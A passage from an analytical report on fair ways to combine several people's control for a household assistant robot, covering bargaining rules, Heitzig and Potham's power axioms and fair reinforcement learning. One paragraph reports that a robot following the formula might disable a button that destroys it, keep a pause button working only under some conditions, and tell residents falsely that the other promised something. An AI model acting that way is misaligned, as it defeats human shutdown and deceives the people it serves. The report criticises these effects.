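Xu and Yoshihara apply this reasoning to opportunity sets, and their work is the nearest published analogue to bargaining over control. In their model, people divide goods, and each person's share determines which combinations of living conditions they could achieve. One of their examples is a school board that distributes resources to equalise children's opportunities for jobs and further study. The model ranks everyone's opportunity sets on a common scale. The egalitarian rule is then the only one that satisfies weak efficiency, symmetry, independence and a requirement to treat equally ranked sets alike. Bits of empowerment could supply the ranking, but the conclusion would then depend on a bit meaning the same for Ana as for Ben.

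A different difficulty with Kalai–Smorodinsky is that it can waste control when there are more than two people, though not when there are only two. Suppose the robot can divide one bit of control between Ana and Cleo, and can also give Ben a bit without taking any from them. Kalai–Smorodinsky gives everyone the same fraction of their maximum gain, which is one bit each. Ana and Cleo cannot both get more than half a bit, so Ben gets only half a bit too, and his other half is wasted. The Nash rule gives Ben his full bit.

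*Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai, 1983) extends the rule to larger groups by raising the smallest fraction first, then the next smallest, and so on. In the example, this gives Ben the whole bit. Imai's axioms require individual monotonicity only for comparable problems, and independence only when the maximum gains do not change. The extension works, but a designer has more to explain to the residents.

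### When people follow different rules

After the first upgrade, Ana would prefer the Nash rule, which gives her 1 bit, and Ben would prefer either rival rule, which gives him 0.77 bits. Each would therefore favour the axioms that support their preferred rule. Nalebuff (2019) describes a real negotiation over a $5 million saving, in which one side was 2,000 times the size of the other, and observes that each side picks the perspective that favours it.

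Ana and Ben can argue about the rule before switching on a shared robot, but if each has their own assistant, the disagreement can surface later, between the assistants. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021) considers two companies that separately train AI systems to act for them, then deploy the systems together without agreeing on what counts as a fair outcome. The paper calls it normative disagreement when the systems optimise different welfare functions, such as the sum, the minimum or the Nash product.

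Some outcomes are unreasonable whether they are judged by the total, the minimum or the product. If the two sides could have 15 and 10, insisting on 1 and 11 has no impartial defence, because all three measures are lower. The choice is harder in asymmetric games where reasonable principles favour different outcomes. In one example, the two players must choose the same action to get anything. One action has the highest total, the other has the highest minimum, and a shared coin toss between the two has the highest product.

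Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of learning agents and then matched agents from different pairs. These newly matched agents usually cooperated in social dilemmas with a single obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In two asymmetric bargaining games, performance fell slightly when both agents had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones. In one of those games, players collect coins on a grid, and the coin they must collect together benefits one of them more. An agent aiming for a more equal split sometimes took a coin of its own. Its partner classified some of these moves as cheating and punished them.

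The games were small, the agents had access to each other's rewards, and none of the scores measured empowerment. But the games show that two agents can each follow an impartial rule and still do badly together. If Ana's assistant reserves enough of the flat to give her 1 bit of empowerment and Ben's reserves enough to give him 0.77 bits, the plans conflict, and both residents could end up near their fallbacks.

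Stastny and colleagues then gave each agent a set of acceptable welfare functions and let it switch when its partner seemed to be following a different one. Coordination failed only when the two sets shared no function. But a partner can exploit this flexibility. If Ben's assistant accepts either rule and Ana's accepts only Nash, they will settle on Nash, and Ana does best if her assistant refuses to compromise.

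Kıbrıs describes a procedure, due to Eric van Damme, for settling disputes over which rule to use. Each person names a rule. If the two rules give different outcomes, each person is capped at what their own rule gave them, and both rules are applied again to the outcomes that remain. After the first upgrade, Ana names Nash and Ben names Kalai–Smorodinsky, so the procedure caps Ana at 1 bit and Ben at 0.77. The Nash proposal stays at (1, 0.7) because that outcome is still available. Kalai–Smorodinsky depends on Ben's maximum, which is now lower, so it gives him only 0.72, then 0.706 in the next round, approaching 0.7. For a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both people to name Nash.

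This supports the Nash rule as a settlement between people who cannot agree on what is fair. It is weaker evidence that the rule is fair, because the procedure prevents anyone from getting more than they claimed. That limit leaves the Nash proposal unchanged because the Nash rule satisfies independence, the axiom that Ben's preferred rule rejects.

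## Do fairness axioms for human power favour a Nash product?

Theorists designed the bargaining rules for utility, so applying them to control takes some adaptation. Heitzig and Potham instead listed conditions that a fair measure of several people's power should meet, then derived a formula from them. Their proof allows multiplying option counts until a late step, where conditions about inequality rule it out. They do not discuss multiplying bits, so this report derives its test of that rule, below, from their axioms.

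In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (July 2025), Heitzig and Potham chose a formula for combining people's power because it had properties they wanted. The August 2026 version of the scheme derives the same kind of formula from axioms.

### Power as the chance of attaining goals

In this scheme, a goal is a set of states of the world, such as all the states in which Ana is on the balcony. For each goal she might have, the robot works out how likely she would be to attain it if she tried. This is her capability C for that goal. It is 1 if she has already attained the goal and 0 if she cannot reach it. Otherwise, it is the average of C one step later, multiplied by a discount factor γ slightly below 1, so slower routes count for less. The robot does not guess which goals Ana really has. It combines her capabilities for all possible goals into her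 individual power, measured in bits:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ, summed over her possible goals.

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which gives more weight to outcomes that a person can attain reliably, and Heitzig and Potham suggest setting it to 2. Suppose Ana can choose between two certain outcomes. Ignoring the discount, her power is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If she can instead choose only between two coin tosses, each with its own pair of outcomes, she can attain any of four outcomes with probability one half, so the sum is 4 × ¼ = 1 and her power is 0 bits. Her empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, because an observer who saw the outcome could tell which option she had chosen.

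Individual power is at least as large as empowerment when a person makes one choice, every outcome is a possible goal, ζ is 1, and the person always picks the best action for their goal. For example, the two-way switch that does the opposite of what Ana intends 11 per cent of the time gives her about 0.5 bits of empowerment and 0.83 bits of power.

This relationship can fail if the person makes mistakes, which lower individual power but not empowerment. Suppose Ana is about 7.4 times as likely to pick the action that serves her goal as any particular other action. With ζ at 2, her power peaks at about 1.1 bits when she has six options. With twenty options it falls to 0.65 bits, because she picks the wrong one so often. A robot that maximised her empowerment would still give her as many options as it could.

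Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example where the two measures favour opposite policies. A person has four possible goals and three steps to act. One robot policy blocks all four goals but lets the person flip seven unrelated switches, which gives 9 bits of empowerment. The other disables the switches and lets the person attain any of the goals, which gives 3.7 bits. Even in 1,000 random environments without such distractions, the two measures ranked situations only roughly alike, with an average rank correlation of 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order every time. A theorem about combining people's power might therefore not hold for their empowerment.

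### One number for everybody

To combine individual powers, Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over people.

The parameter ξ > 0 sets how strongly the rule favours people with little power. If N = 2^I is a person's option count, that person contributes 1/N^ξ to the sum, and P rises as the sum falls. At ξ = 1, someone with 100 options contributes 0.01 and someone with a single option contributes 1, so the robot has much more to gain by helping the second person. P then ranks outcomes as the harmonic mean of option counts does. As ξ grows, the ranking approaches a ranking by the smallest option count.

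For the three policies in the flat, we assume each outcome is certain and counts as one goal, so individual power equals empowerment.

| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options (Ana, Ben) | 128, 1 | 16, 4 | 5, 5 | |
| P at ξ = 1 | −0.01 | 1.68 | 1.32 | Policy 2 |
| P at ξ = 2 | 0.00 | 3.91 | 3.64 | Policy 2 |
| P at ξ = 3 | 0.00 | 5.98 | 5.97 | Policy 2 |
| P at ξ = 4 | 0.00 | 7.99 | 8.29 | Policy 3 |

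The choice switches from policy 2 to policy 3 just above ξ = 3. Heitzig and Potham (2025) set ξ to 1, which gives the same choice here as the product of bits. The two rules choose differently if policy 1 leaves Ben three options instead of one. The product of bits then prefers policy 1, but P at ξ = 1 still prefers policy 2, because the contributions add up to 0.31 under policy 2 and 0.34 under policy 1. At policy 2, a small gain in bits counts four times as much for Ben as for Ana under P with ξ = 1, and twice as much under the product of bits.

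P can favour the worse-off person less than the Nash product does. If the robot's full day of work would give Ana 10 bits or Ben 0.1, and both start from zero, the Nash product gives each of them half the day. P at ξ = 1 gives Ana about two thirds of it, because the robot can do so little for Ben even in a full day.

The formula uses people's total power and has no disagreement point, so it doesn't require choosing fallbacks, but it also does nothing to preserve what each person had before the robot arrived. Cleo, who has no control from her bed, contributes 1 to the sum under every policy, so P can still rank the policies by what they do for Ana and Ben.

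### From the axioms to the formula

Heitzig and Potham assume that P depends only on individuals' power and increases smoothly with each person's power. Most of the further restrictions on P come from the following conditions.

- Anonymity: it matters how power is distributed, but not who holds which share.
- Independence: if someone has the same power under two policies, the ranking of the policies does not depend on how much that is.
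- Disempowerment focus: adding a person whose power grows without limit leaves P unchanged in the limit.
- Delay invariance: if all of everyone's capabilities shrink by the same factor, the ranking stays the same.
- Pigou–Dalton: the same principle as before, applied to transfers of bits.
- Limited trade-off: when two people are equally powerful, there are some losses to one of them that no gain to the other can make up for.

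The economist Gérard Debreu proved that any continuous ranking that satisfies independence must transform each person's power with some function f and add the results. Both Nash products have this form. For the product of option counts, f is the number of bits, and for the product of bits, f is the logarithm of that number.

Delay invariance then narrows down f. Multiplying all of a person's capabilities by 0.84 lowers their power by half a bit when ζ is 2, however much power they had. The ranking must therefore stay the same when everyone loses the same number of bits. Suppose f is smooth. The slope of f at Ana's score, compared with the slope at Ben's, gives the weight of a small gain for her relative to one for him. If the ranking survives every common loss, this relative weight can depend only on the gap between their scores. The slope must then change by a constant factor with each extra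 bit, or not change at all. Apart from constants, this leaves three functions of the option count N:

- N^ξ, which gives more weight to a bit for somebody who already has many;
- log₂ N, which gives every bit the same weight;
- −N^(−ξ), which gives more weight to a bit for somebody who has few.

Adding up each person's log₂ N, where N is their number of options, gives the logarithm of the product of the option counts, so that product is one of the three kinds of rule left at this step.

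Two of Heitzig and Potham's conditions each exclude log₂ N. Pigou–Dalton requires that transferring bits to the less powerful person be an improvement, but log₂ N gives the same total before and after. Limited trade-off requires f to have an upper bound, and log₂ N has none, so a large enough gain for Ana can always offset a loss for Ben. Both conditions also exclude N^ξ, which leaves only −N^(−ξ). A final condition fixes the logarithm outside the sum by requiring that, if one person's situation consists of two unrelated parts, the values of P for the parts add up to P for the whole.

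The proof uses Pigou–Dalton or limited trade-off for this step, but disempowerment focus would be enough. If f had no upper bound, an added person whose power kept growing would eventually outweigh everyone else's contribution, and P could not stay unchanged. Disempowerment focus, which comes early in the list of axioms, therefore already rules out the product of option counts.

### Testing both Nash products

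The table shows which conditions each product meets. Several answers for the product of bits depend on whether anyone can have exactly zero.

| Condition | Product of option counts | Product of bits, all above zero | Product of bits, zeros allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rises with each person's power | Yes | Yes | No |
| Independence | Yes | Yes | No |
| Disempowerment focus | No | No | No |
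| Delay invariance | Yes | No | No |
| Pigou–Dalton, in bits | No | Yes | No |
| Limited trade-off | No | No | Yes |
| Adds up for one person | Yes, after taking the logarithm | Yes | Yes |

The product of bits departs most clearly from Heitzig and Potham's scheme on delay invariance. Suppose one policy gives Ana 9 bits and Ben 1, and another gives them 4 and 2. The first has the larger product, 9 against 8. If everyone loses half a bit under both policies, the products become 8.5 × 0.5 = 4.25 and 3.5 × 1.5 = 5.25, so the second policy now has the larger product. The loss halves Ben's score under the first policy but reduces it by only a quarter under the second.

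The failures at zero all come from cases like Cleo's, where every policy's product is zero. The ranking of policies 2 and 3 then depends on someone the choice does not affect. Moving a bit from Ana to Ben also leaves the product at zero, although it would be an improvement under Pigou–Dalton.

Zero has the opposite effect on limited trade-off, which requires only that some losses be impossible to make up. If Ana and Ben start with 1 bit each and Ben falls to zero, no gain for Ana can restore the product. Without zeros, the product of bits formally fails the condition, but this matters little when only two people are involved. If Ben falls to a thousandth of a bit, Ana needs more than 1,000 bits to make up for it, which corresponds to a number of options more than 300 digits long.

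### Protecting a person's last choice

Corollary 4.1 of the 2026 paper shows how strongly P protects people with little power. Suppose one person falls from 1 bit of power to 0, losing their last choice between two options, while k other people each rise from 1 bit. If k is at most 2^ξ − 1, no gain for the others can make up for the loss.

With ξ at 1, this prevents one person's gain from outweighing another's loss of all but one option. Suppose Ana and Ben start with two options each, contributing ½ + ½ = 1 to the sum. If Ben is left with a single option, he alone contributes 1, so the total exceeds 1 however many options Ana gets. The protection can fail if a third person, who also starts with two options, gains alongside Ana. The total then starts at 1.5, and it falls if Ana and the third person each end up with more than four options.

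With ξ at 2, the protection holds against three other people. Each of the four starts by contributing ¼, for a total of 1, and the person who loses their choice then contributes 1 alone. With four others, the total starts at 1.25, and giving each of them more than four options can again make up for the loss.

Heitzig and Potham defend this strictness by appealing to minimal individual rights. However, delay invariance means the rule cannot treat the last bit differently from any other. Suppose Ana and Ben have 1,024 options each, and a policy would cut Ben's to 512. At ξ = 1, Ben would then contribute 1/512, as much as he and Ana contributed together before. No gain for Ana, even a billion options, could make up for that. A right to keep more than 512 options is much harder to justify as a minimum than a right to keep at least one choice.

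The guarantee also applies only when the others start with at least 1 bit. If Cleo has no control, P at ξ = 1 lets the robot take Ben's last choice to give her slightly more than two options. That may be acceptable, since Ben and Cleo roughly swap levels of control.

Large groups are a more serious problem. In the earlier example of the block of flats, everyone has 4 bits except one resident, who has 2. A new policy would give each of the others another 0.05 bits. The table shows how far that resident's empowerment could fall before the policy stopped being an improvement.

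| Number of others who gain | Product of bits | P at ξ = 1 | P at ξ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.77 | 1.88 | 1.97 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 1.11 | 1.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.000008 | 0 | 0.81 |

At ξ = 1, the robot can take everything from the resident under P if there are about 350 neighbours. Under the corollary, a designer would need ξ of about 10 to protect a last choice against a thousand others. In the flat, ξ = 4 was already enough to take 11 options from Ana so that Ben could have one more.

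### How much the axioms assume

Anonymity and independence are fairly easy to accept. Many rules meet both, and the product of option counts always does, so the choice between rules depends on the other conditions.

The disempowerment focus axiom comes close to assuming the conclusion. Heitzig and Potham openly adopt it because their main worry is disempowerment and they want the most powerful people to have no weight in the limit. Someone who shares that aim may welcome the axiom, but it offers no argument against the view that a doubling of options is worth the same to everyone. Limited trade-off has the same weakness, since it directly denies that large gains can always compensate for a loss.

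Pigou–Dalton sounds more neutral, but its effect depends on the unit. At policy 2, moving one bit from Ana to Ben leaves the product of option counts at 64, but moving one option raises it to 75. This product therefore satisfies Pigou–Dalton if we transfer options but fails it if we transfer bits. The axioms use bits because Heitzig and Potham want the power someone has in unrelated parts of their life to add up. That is a reason to measure one person's power in bits, but it does not settle which kind of transfer between people is fair.

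Delay invariance has the best independent support. In 2025 Heitzig and Potham argued that a new source of uncertainty should not change what the robot does if it multiplies everybody's chances of success by the same factor. This is reasonable, but such uncertainty affects empowerment differently. If something visibly goes wrong 16 per cent of the time and a person's action then has no effect, individual power falls by a fixed number of bits, while empowerment is multiplied by 0.84. If the (9, 1) and (4, 2) policies are scored in empowerment, their products fall from 9 and 8 to 6.4 and 5.6, and the order stays the same.

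The product of bits therefore passes this version of the test when the bits measure empowerment, but P can fail it. At ξ = 4, P selects policy 3. If half of everyone's actions visibly failed, each person's empowerment would halve and P would select policy 2, as it does at ξ = 2. The counterexample to the product of bits is thus a good objection to multiplying Heitzig and Potham's measure of power, but a much weaker objection to multiplying empowerment.

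A stronger form of delay invariance would lead to a Nash product. Suppose the ranking also had to stay the same when only one person's capabilities shrank by the same factor under every policy. This shrinkage divides that person's option counts by a constant, so the requirement is scale invariance applied to option counts. Moulin's result, given in the discussion of scale invariance, then implies that the product of option counts is the only acceptable rule that treats people alike.

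Whether to accept the stronger axiom depends on how the robot's priorities should change when one person suffers a setback. If Ben loses 2 bits under both policy 2 and policy 3, P at ξ = 1 switches from ranking policy 2 higher to ranking policy 3 higher, which helps him. The product of option counts still ranks policy 2 higher. Designers who want the robot to do more for people as their lives become harder should reject the stronger axiom, and with it this argument for the product.

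The theorem also has a technical gap. The 2026 version requires that in every state of the world, each person has already attained at least one of their possible goals. This ensures that power is never negative. But the capability for an attained goal is 1, and a capability that has shrunk by a factor below 1 is always less than 1. Read literally, the requirement therefore means that the situation described by delay invariance never arises, so the axiom excludes nothing. Other rules would then meet all the conditions, such as one based on adding up −1/(1 + I). The proof also conflicts with the requirement, because it lets power take any real value. Requiring only that each person has some chance of attaining at least one goal would remove the conflict. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drop the original requirement in their work on the same measure.

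### What a robot that followed the formula might do

Heitzig and Potham work out some likely behaviour in simple models, using an objective that also combines P over time and over uncertain futures. If power rises in proportion to resources, a robot that divides resources between two people will generally prefer an equal split. The robot will also check some instructions before acting. If a person makes a mistake 10 per cent of the time and discounts each step by 1 per cent, the best policy is to ask for confirmation once, which raises the person's capability of getting what they want from about 0.89 to 0.96.

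Other predictions are less reassuring. The robot would often disable a button that destroys it, because being destroyed would permanently end its help. It would usually leave a pause button working. But in one numerical example, where a person has 100 bits of power with the robot active and 90 without it, the robot leaves the button working only if it expects the person to pause it in less than about one step in eleven. It might also give people false beliefs about each other when accurate ones would make their goals harder to attain. In the flat, it could falsely tell Ana and Ben that the other has promised to keep the hallway clear, if neither would keep it clear without that promise.

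Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, since the effects occur only when they raise aggregate human power. That defence assumes that P includes everything that matters about power, but they recommend against fully maximising P because it will almost certainly miss some important aspects. They also leave out people's ability to influence each other's power, which is central when Ana can block Ben's door with a bicycle.

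They concede that the degree of inequality aversion may seem extreme, and they call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach and for tests with real people. They announced a companion paper on estimating the measures at scale and validating the approach empirically, but it does not appear to have been published. The closest thing to a critique is a paper by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, including Heitzig. They do not claim that individual power is a safe objective by itself, and they mention a separate manuscript on how an AI that maximises people's ability to attain goals could game the choice of which goals count. The one experiment that Heitzig and Potham reported in 2025 had a single simulated person, so the robot never had to trade one person's power against another's.

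## Can an AI be made to maximise such a product, and what have experiments shown?

No published system appears to maximise the product of several people's empowerment, measured in bits. Researchers have built many of the parts it would need, mostly for other purposes. These include algorithms that maximise Nash products of rewards, a method for computing many agents' empowerment at once, and an assistant that maximises the sum of two people's empowerment. These parts are hard to combine because randomness affects empowerment differently from how it affects utility.

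### Lotteries work only if people know the result

Nash's theorem assumes that the feasible set is convex and compact, as the tutorial *Game theory and the frequency selective interference channel* (2009) states it. A compact set is bounded and includes its edge. Lotteries make the set convex for expected utility, but they make it convex for empowerment only if people learn the lottery's result before they act.

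To see why, suppose the robot secretly tosses a coin Z to choose between two policies, under which Ana's empowerment is E₁ and E₂. The later state S reveals I(A; S) bits about her action A. If we also told the observer how the coin fell, the observer could not know less about her action. The information would then be the average of what S reveals under each policy, and neither amount can exceed the capacity under that policy:

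I(A; S) ≤ I(A; S | Z) ≤ ½E₁ + ½E₂.

This holds however Ana chooses her actions, so a hidden toss gives her at most the average empowerment. Mathematically, capacity is a convex function of the channel. If the robot announces the result first, she can adapt to the chosen policy and gets exactly the average.

A robot that chooses between policies by a hidden coin toss can even remove all of a person's control. Suppose one policy leaves a two-way light switch as it is and another reverses it. Ana has 1 bit of empowerment under either policy, because she can learn which way the switch works. If the robot secretly tosses a coin before each press to choose the policy, the light comes on half the time whatever she does, and she has 0 bits.

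The loss is smaller in the moving-boxes example, where a coin decides whose passage the robot clears. Suppose that when the robot blocks Ana's passage, she can still reach the bathroom, but if she sets off for the kitchen or the balcony, she ends up back in her bedroom. Ben's side of the flat works the same way. The fallbacks are 1 bit each, as before.

| What people know and what counts as the later state | Bits each | Product of gains |
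|---|---|---|
| They know the result before they act | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| They act without knowing, and the later state includes the boxes | 1.45 | 0.20 |
| They act without knowing, and the later state is only their own position | 1.32 | 0.10 |

A robot that draws lots to decide who gets the clear passage should therefore announce the result before anyone sets off. The same applies to smaller amounts of randomness. Many learning algorithms vary their actions at random to find out what works, and people lose some control if they cannot predict those variations.

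### Adding up control over time

An assistant acts over many days, so we have to decide whether to multiply people's empowerment each day or add up each person's total first. Suppose Ana has 4 bits today and Ben has none, and tomorrow they swap. The product is 0 on both days, but each person's total is 4 bits, so the product of the totals is 16. If they each have 1.5 bits on both days, the daily product is 2.25 and the product of the totals is 9. The steady plan therefore scores higher if we multiply each day, but taking turns scores higher if we multiply the totals.

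Chance adds another choice. In the third plan below, the robot tosses a coin once and gives the winner 4 bits on both days.

| Plan | Daily products, added up | Product of totals, averaged over the toss | Product of expected totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take turns | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Steady | 4.5 | 9 | 9 |
| One toss for both days | 0 | 0 | 16 |

A single toss ranks above the steady plan only in the last column, even though it leaves somebody without control for the whole period. The middle column matches how Fan and colleagues score a policy, with rewards added up over each run.

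Taking turns may be harmless if each turn is short. Few people would mind losing control of the kitchen for five minutes, but being confined to one room every other day is a serious restriction. If the totals are the same, a product of totals gives both arrangements the same score, while a daily product can score them differently, depending on the horizon. If we look two days ahead, Ben's empowerment today includes what he will be able to do tomorrow, so it need not be zero. If we look one hour ahead, it is zero all day. The horizon should therefore be about as long as people can reasonably wait.

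### How hard is it to find the best policy?

Multiplying at each step is the easiest version to compute, provided the robot can assign a fixed number to each person's empowerment in each state of the flat. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then use the product in each state as its reward.

*Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* shows that standard optimisation methods can also find the policy that maximises the product of people's expected totals, if the robot knows how the world responds to its actions. Each person's expected total is the sum of the rewards for taking each action in each state, weighted by how often the robot does so. The logarithm of the product is a concave function of those weights, so it has no lower peaks where a search could get stuck. The paper also proves that the resulting policy gives each of n people at least 1/n of what they would get under the maximin policy.

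Maximising the average, over runs, of the product of people's totals is much harder. Fan and colleagues prove this with a problem that could easily come up in a household, where a robot hands each item on a list to one of several people who value the items differently. The best policy is the one that produces the division with the largest Nash product. Earlier work had shown that no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best division in every case, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. The problem is hard even when nothing happens by chance. However, this is a worst-case result about large problems. With two people and twelve items there are only 4,096 divisions, and a computer can check them all.

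They also show that the robot needs memory. In their example, chance first gives one of n people a reward of 1. The robot then picks one person to leave out and gives everybody else 1. If it remembers who has already had a reward, it can leave out that person, and everyone ends up with 1. If its policy depends only on the current state, it leaves out the right person with probability only 1/n. Otherwise, somebody ends up with nothing and the Nash product is zero. The expected Nash welfare is therefore 1/n instead of 1.

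Fan and colleagues' algorithm, Welfare Q-Learning, keeps a running total of what each person has received and estimates what each could still receive after each possible action. It then picks the action for which the totals plus these estimates give the highest welfare. The estimates provably converge, but Fan and colleagues do not prove that the resulting policy is the best one. In a simulated taxi service with several routes, the algorithm achieved the highest Nash welfare of the methods they tested and the second-highest total reward. Maximising a weighted sum gave the highest total reward but the lowest Nash welfare, because no choice of weights made the taxi serve every route. Learning slowed as the number of routes grew.

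A second simulation tested scale invariance. Agents collected gold, gems and swords, and the experimenters then raised the reward for swords. The agent that maximised a weighted sum switched to swords and neglected gems, while the Nash agent collected roughly the same mixture as before. The experimenters added a small constant to each reward to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, so the experiments used the repaired product that we considered for Cleo.

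A more general way to give the robot a memory is to make the running totals part of the state. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for welfare functions that rank people from worst-off to best-off, and rewards the assistant for each change in welfare. The same method works for a Nash product. If Ana has 4 bits in total and Ben has none, giving Ben 4 bits raises the product from 0 to 16, so the robot earns a reward of 16 for that step. The drawback is that each additional resident multiplies the number of states. If the robot distinguishes 100 levels for each total, two residents multiply the number of states by 10,000 and five by 10 billion.

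Designers may not need to commit to the Nash product before running the search. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) look for a small set of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for every power mean from the sum to the minimum. In our three-policy example, policy 2 alone scores within 15 per cent of the best under every one of these rules. People could choose from a short list of policies without first agreeing on a value of p.

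### Where empowerment breaks the method

These algorithms assume that each state has a fixed reward, but a reward based on empowerment often changes with the robot's policy, even when the state is the same. For example, Ana's empowerment this morning depends on whether the robot will keep the balcony clear for the next hour.

The convexity of capacity makes the search harder. Suppose the robot currently reverses Ana's switch, and that leaving it alone would be just as good for her and better for Ben. A learning algorithm that changes the robot's probabilities gradually would have to pass through the point where the robot reverses the switch half the time. Ana has no control at that point, so the product of bits falls to zero. An algorithm that takes only steps that raise the product would therefore never reach the better policy. It could compare complete policies instead, but the number of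 policies grows very quickly with the size of the flat.

One way around this is to compute everyone's empowerment under a fixed assumption about how the robot behaves. Each state then has a fixed score, so the algorithms for rewards apply. However, the score no longer reflects the help the robot would actually give. If Ana cannot open the stiff balcony door but the robot would open it for her, a calculation that assumes an idle robot counts the balcony as out of reach.

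### Learning by trial and error

A robot that does not know how its actions affect people has to learn while serving them. Researchers measure the resulting loss as regret, the total shortfall compared with always following the best policy. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* proves that regret for the Nash product can grow exponentially with the number of people, while its bounds for maximin do not depend on that number.

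Much of that growth comes from the size of the product itself. If each person can earn up to 1 unit of reward at each of ten steps, the product can be at most 100 for two people and 100,000 for five. The paper's upper bound divided by this maximum grows only in proportion to the number of people, so the exponential bound does not imply that learning takes exponentially longer in a larger household. Learning could still be slow if the best attainable product is far below the maximum, because an error that is small compared with the maximum can be large compared with the best attainable product.

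Taking the n-th root removes this effect of scale but can make learning much slower. Zhang and colleagues study multi-armed bandits, where an algorithm repeatedly chooses among a few actions with unknown rewards. For the product, earlier algorithms could halve the average shortfall with about four times as many rounds. For the geometric mean of N people's rewards, they prove that the average shortfall shrinks only as fast as T^(−1/N) in the worst case, where T is the number of rounds. Halving it then takes about four times as many rounds with two people, but about a thousand times as many with ten. This is because the geometric mean is extremely steep near zero, so a tiny error about somebody who has almost nothing can change the score a lot.

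If rewards can change arbitrarily between rounds and the algorithm receives only the results of the action it took, no algorithm can guarantee that the average shortfall will shrink. The shortfall can shrink if the algorithm is also given the results the other actions would have produced. A household robot might be closer to this second case, because it can use its model of the flat to compute people's empowerment under policies it has never tried. The robot would then depend on its model being accurate.

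The robot could also check the facts before deciding. *Fair Algorithms with Probing for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a dispatcher who can test demand in a few districts before assigning drivers to them. The dispatcher tries to make the product of the drivers' earnings large, but each additional test reduces the overall score. The paper gives an algorithm for choosing the tests that has a guaranteed approximation when the distribution of demand is known. For when the distribution is unknown, it gives another algorithm whose average shortfall shrinks over time. In the flat, the robot might test whether Ben can get his walking frame past a pile of boxes before it counts the passage as open.

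More recently, *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) extends the problem to rewards with several components that people weigh differently. *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (2026) studies regret along each run and lists the case of several agents as an open question. All of these papers multiply rewards, and none measures empowerment.

### Several people's empowerment as an interference channel

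Computing empowerment is difficult even for one person, and in a shared flat each person's actions also disturb the channels between the others' actions and their future states. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) treats this as an interference channel, the model engineers use for radio links that share the same frequencies. Each agent's actions are a signal to its own future state, and everyone else's actions are noise.

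To make the calculation manageable, the model approximates how the world responds to small actions by a linear system, and limits how strongly each agent can act. A standard method called water-filling then finds the best way for one agent to spread its effort while the others' behaviour is held fixed. It puts more effort where the agent's actions have a strong effect and there is little noise. The algorithm updates the agents in turn until none can gain by changing alone. The result is a Nash equilibrium between agents who each maximise their own empowerment, not a Nash bargain, because the calculation never multiplies their scores.

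In one experiment, an elastic cord links two motor-driven pendulums, each controlled by an agent that maximises its own empowerment. If one motor is much stronger, its pendulum tends to swing upright and hold the other down. If the motors are similar, both pendulums can reach the upright position, but each agent then generally has less empowerment than a dominant agent would. If one agent instead maximises the other's empowerment, the other can get its pendulum upright with a motor that would otherwise be too weak.

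Shah and colleagues also simulate a flock of 125 agents. When each agent maximises its own empowerment, the flock splits into two streams that move in opposite directions. Under ordinary flocking rules, the agents align and lose individual control. The computation needed for each round of updates grows with the square of the number of agents, but distant agents barely affect each other, so the algorithm could ignore most pairs.

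For Ana and Ben, this model could supply a disagreement point based on what happens when each person acts independently. But it assumes that Ben acts in the way that best reveals his own control, and it treats all his actions as noise for Ana. If he has predictable habits, she has more control than the model indicates.

Engineers have already calculated Nash bargains over capacities of this kind. In *Bargaining over the interference channel*, each of the two users has a utility equal to their data rate, and the disagreement point is the pair of rates they get when they compete. The paper proves that there is a unique Nash bargaining solution, in which neither user could do better without the other doing worse.

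Suppose two people each have a signal 100 times as strong as the background noise, and each person's actions interfere just as strongly with the other's signal. If both act all the time, each has a capacity of ½ log₂(1 + 100/101), or about 0.5 bits per action. If they take equal turns, each averages ¼ log₂ 101, or about 1.66 bits, and the product of their gains is largest. But if the interference is only a hundredth as strong, each gets 2.84 bits when both act all the time, and taking turns would make both worse off.

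In *Cooperative game theory and the Gaussian interference channel* (2007), Leshem and Zehavi simulated two users who could divide up 32 frequency bands. The Nash bargaining solution gave relative gains of 1.5 to 3.5 times over the competitive outcome. They also showed that finding the solution is a convex optimisation problem, which computers can solve reliably.

The disagreement point and the product of gains carry over directly to empowerment, since capacity is measured in bits in both fields, but the easy computation may not. Radio users know the schedule in advance, so dividing time or frequencies between them gives each a proportional share of capacity. The robot would have to announce its plans to achieve the same. When one radio user leaves a frequency band free, the other can use all of it, whereas boxes that the robot moves out of Ana's way may end up in Ben's. Radio users also usually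 want a higher data rate, but Ana may not care about many of the outcomes counted in her bits.

### Disempower-Grid

The experiments that most resemble our flat take place in Disempower-Grid, a set of small simulated worlds. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) introduced it in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, which they later revised as *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. Each world contains an assistant, the user it serves, a bystander, walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each earn a reward for reaching a goal, and in some worlds they must first fetch a key. Both can stand on the same goal square, so one person's success doesn't prevent the other's. The assistant doesn't know their goals.

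The revised version tests 400 randomly generated layouts on 5×5 grids, using an assistant that acts at random as the baseline. These tests produced the disempowerment rates of 27 to 96 per cent mentioned earlier. The trained assistant's objective was either the user's estimated empowerment or a simpler substitute, such as the number of squares the user could reach or how widely the user's final positions varied.

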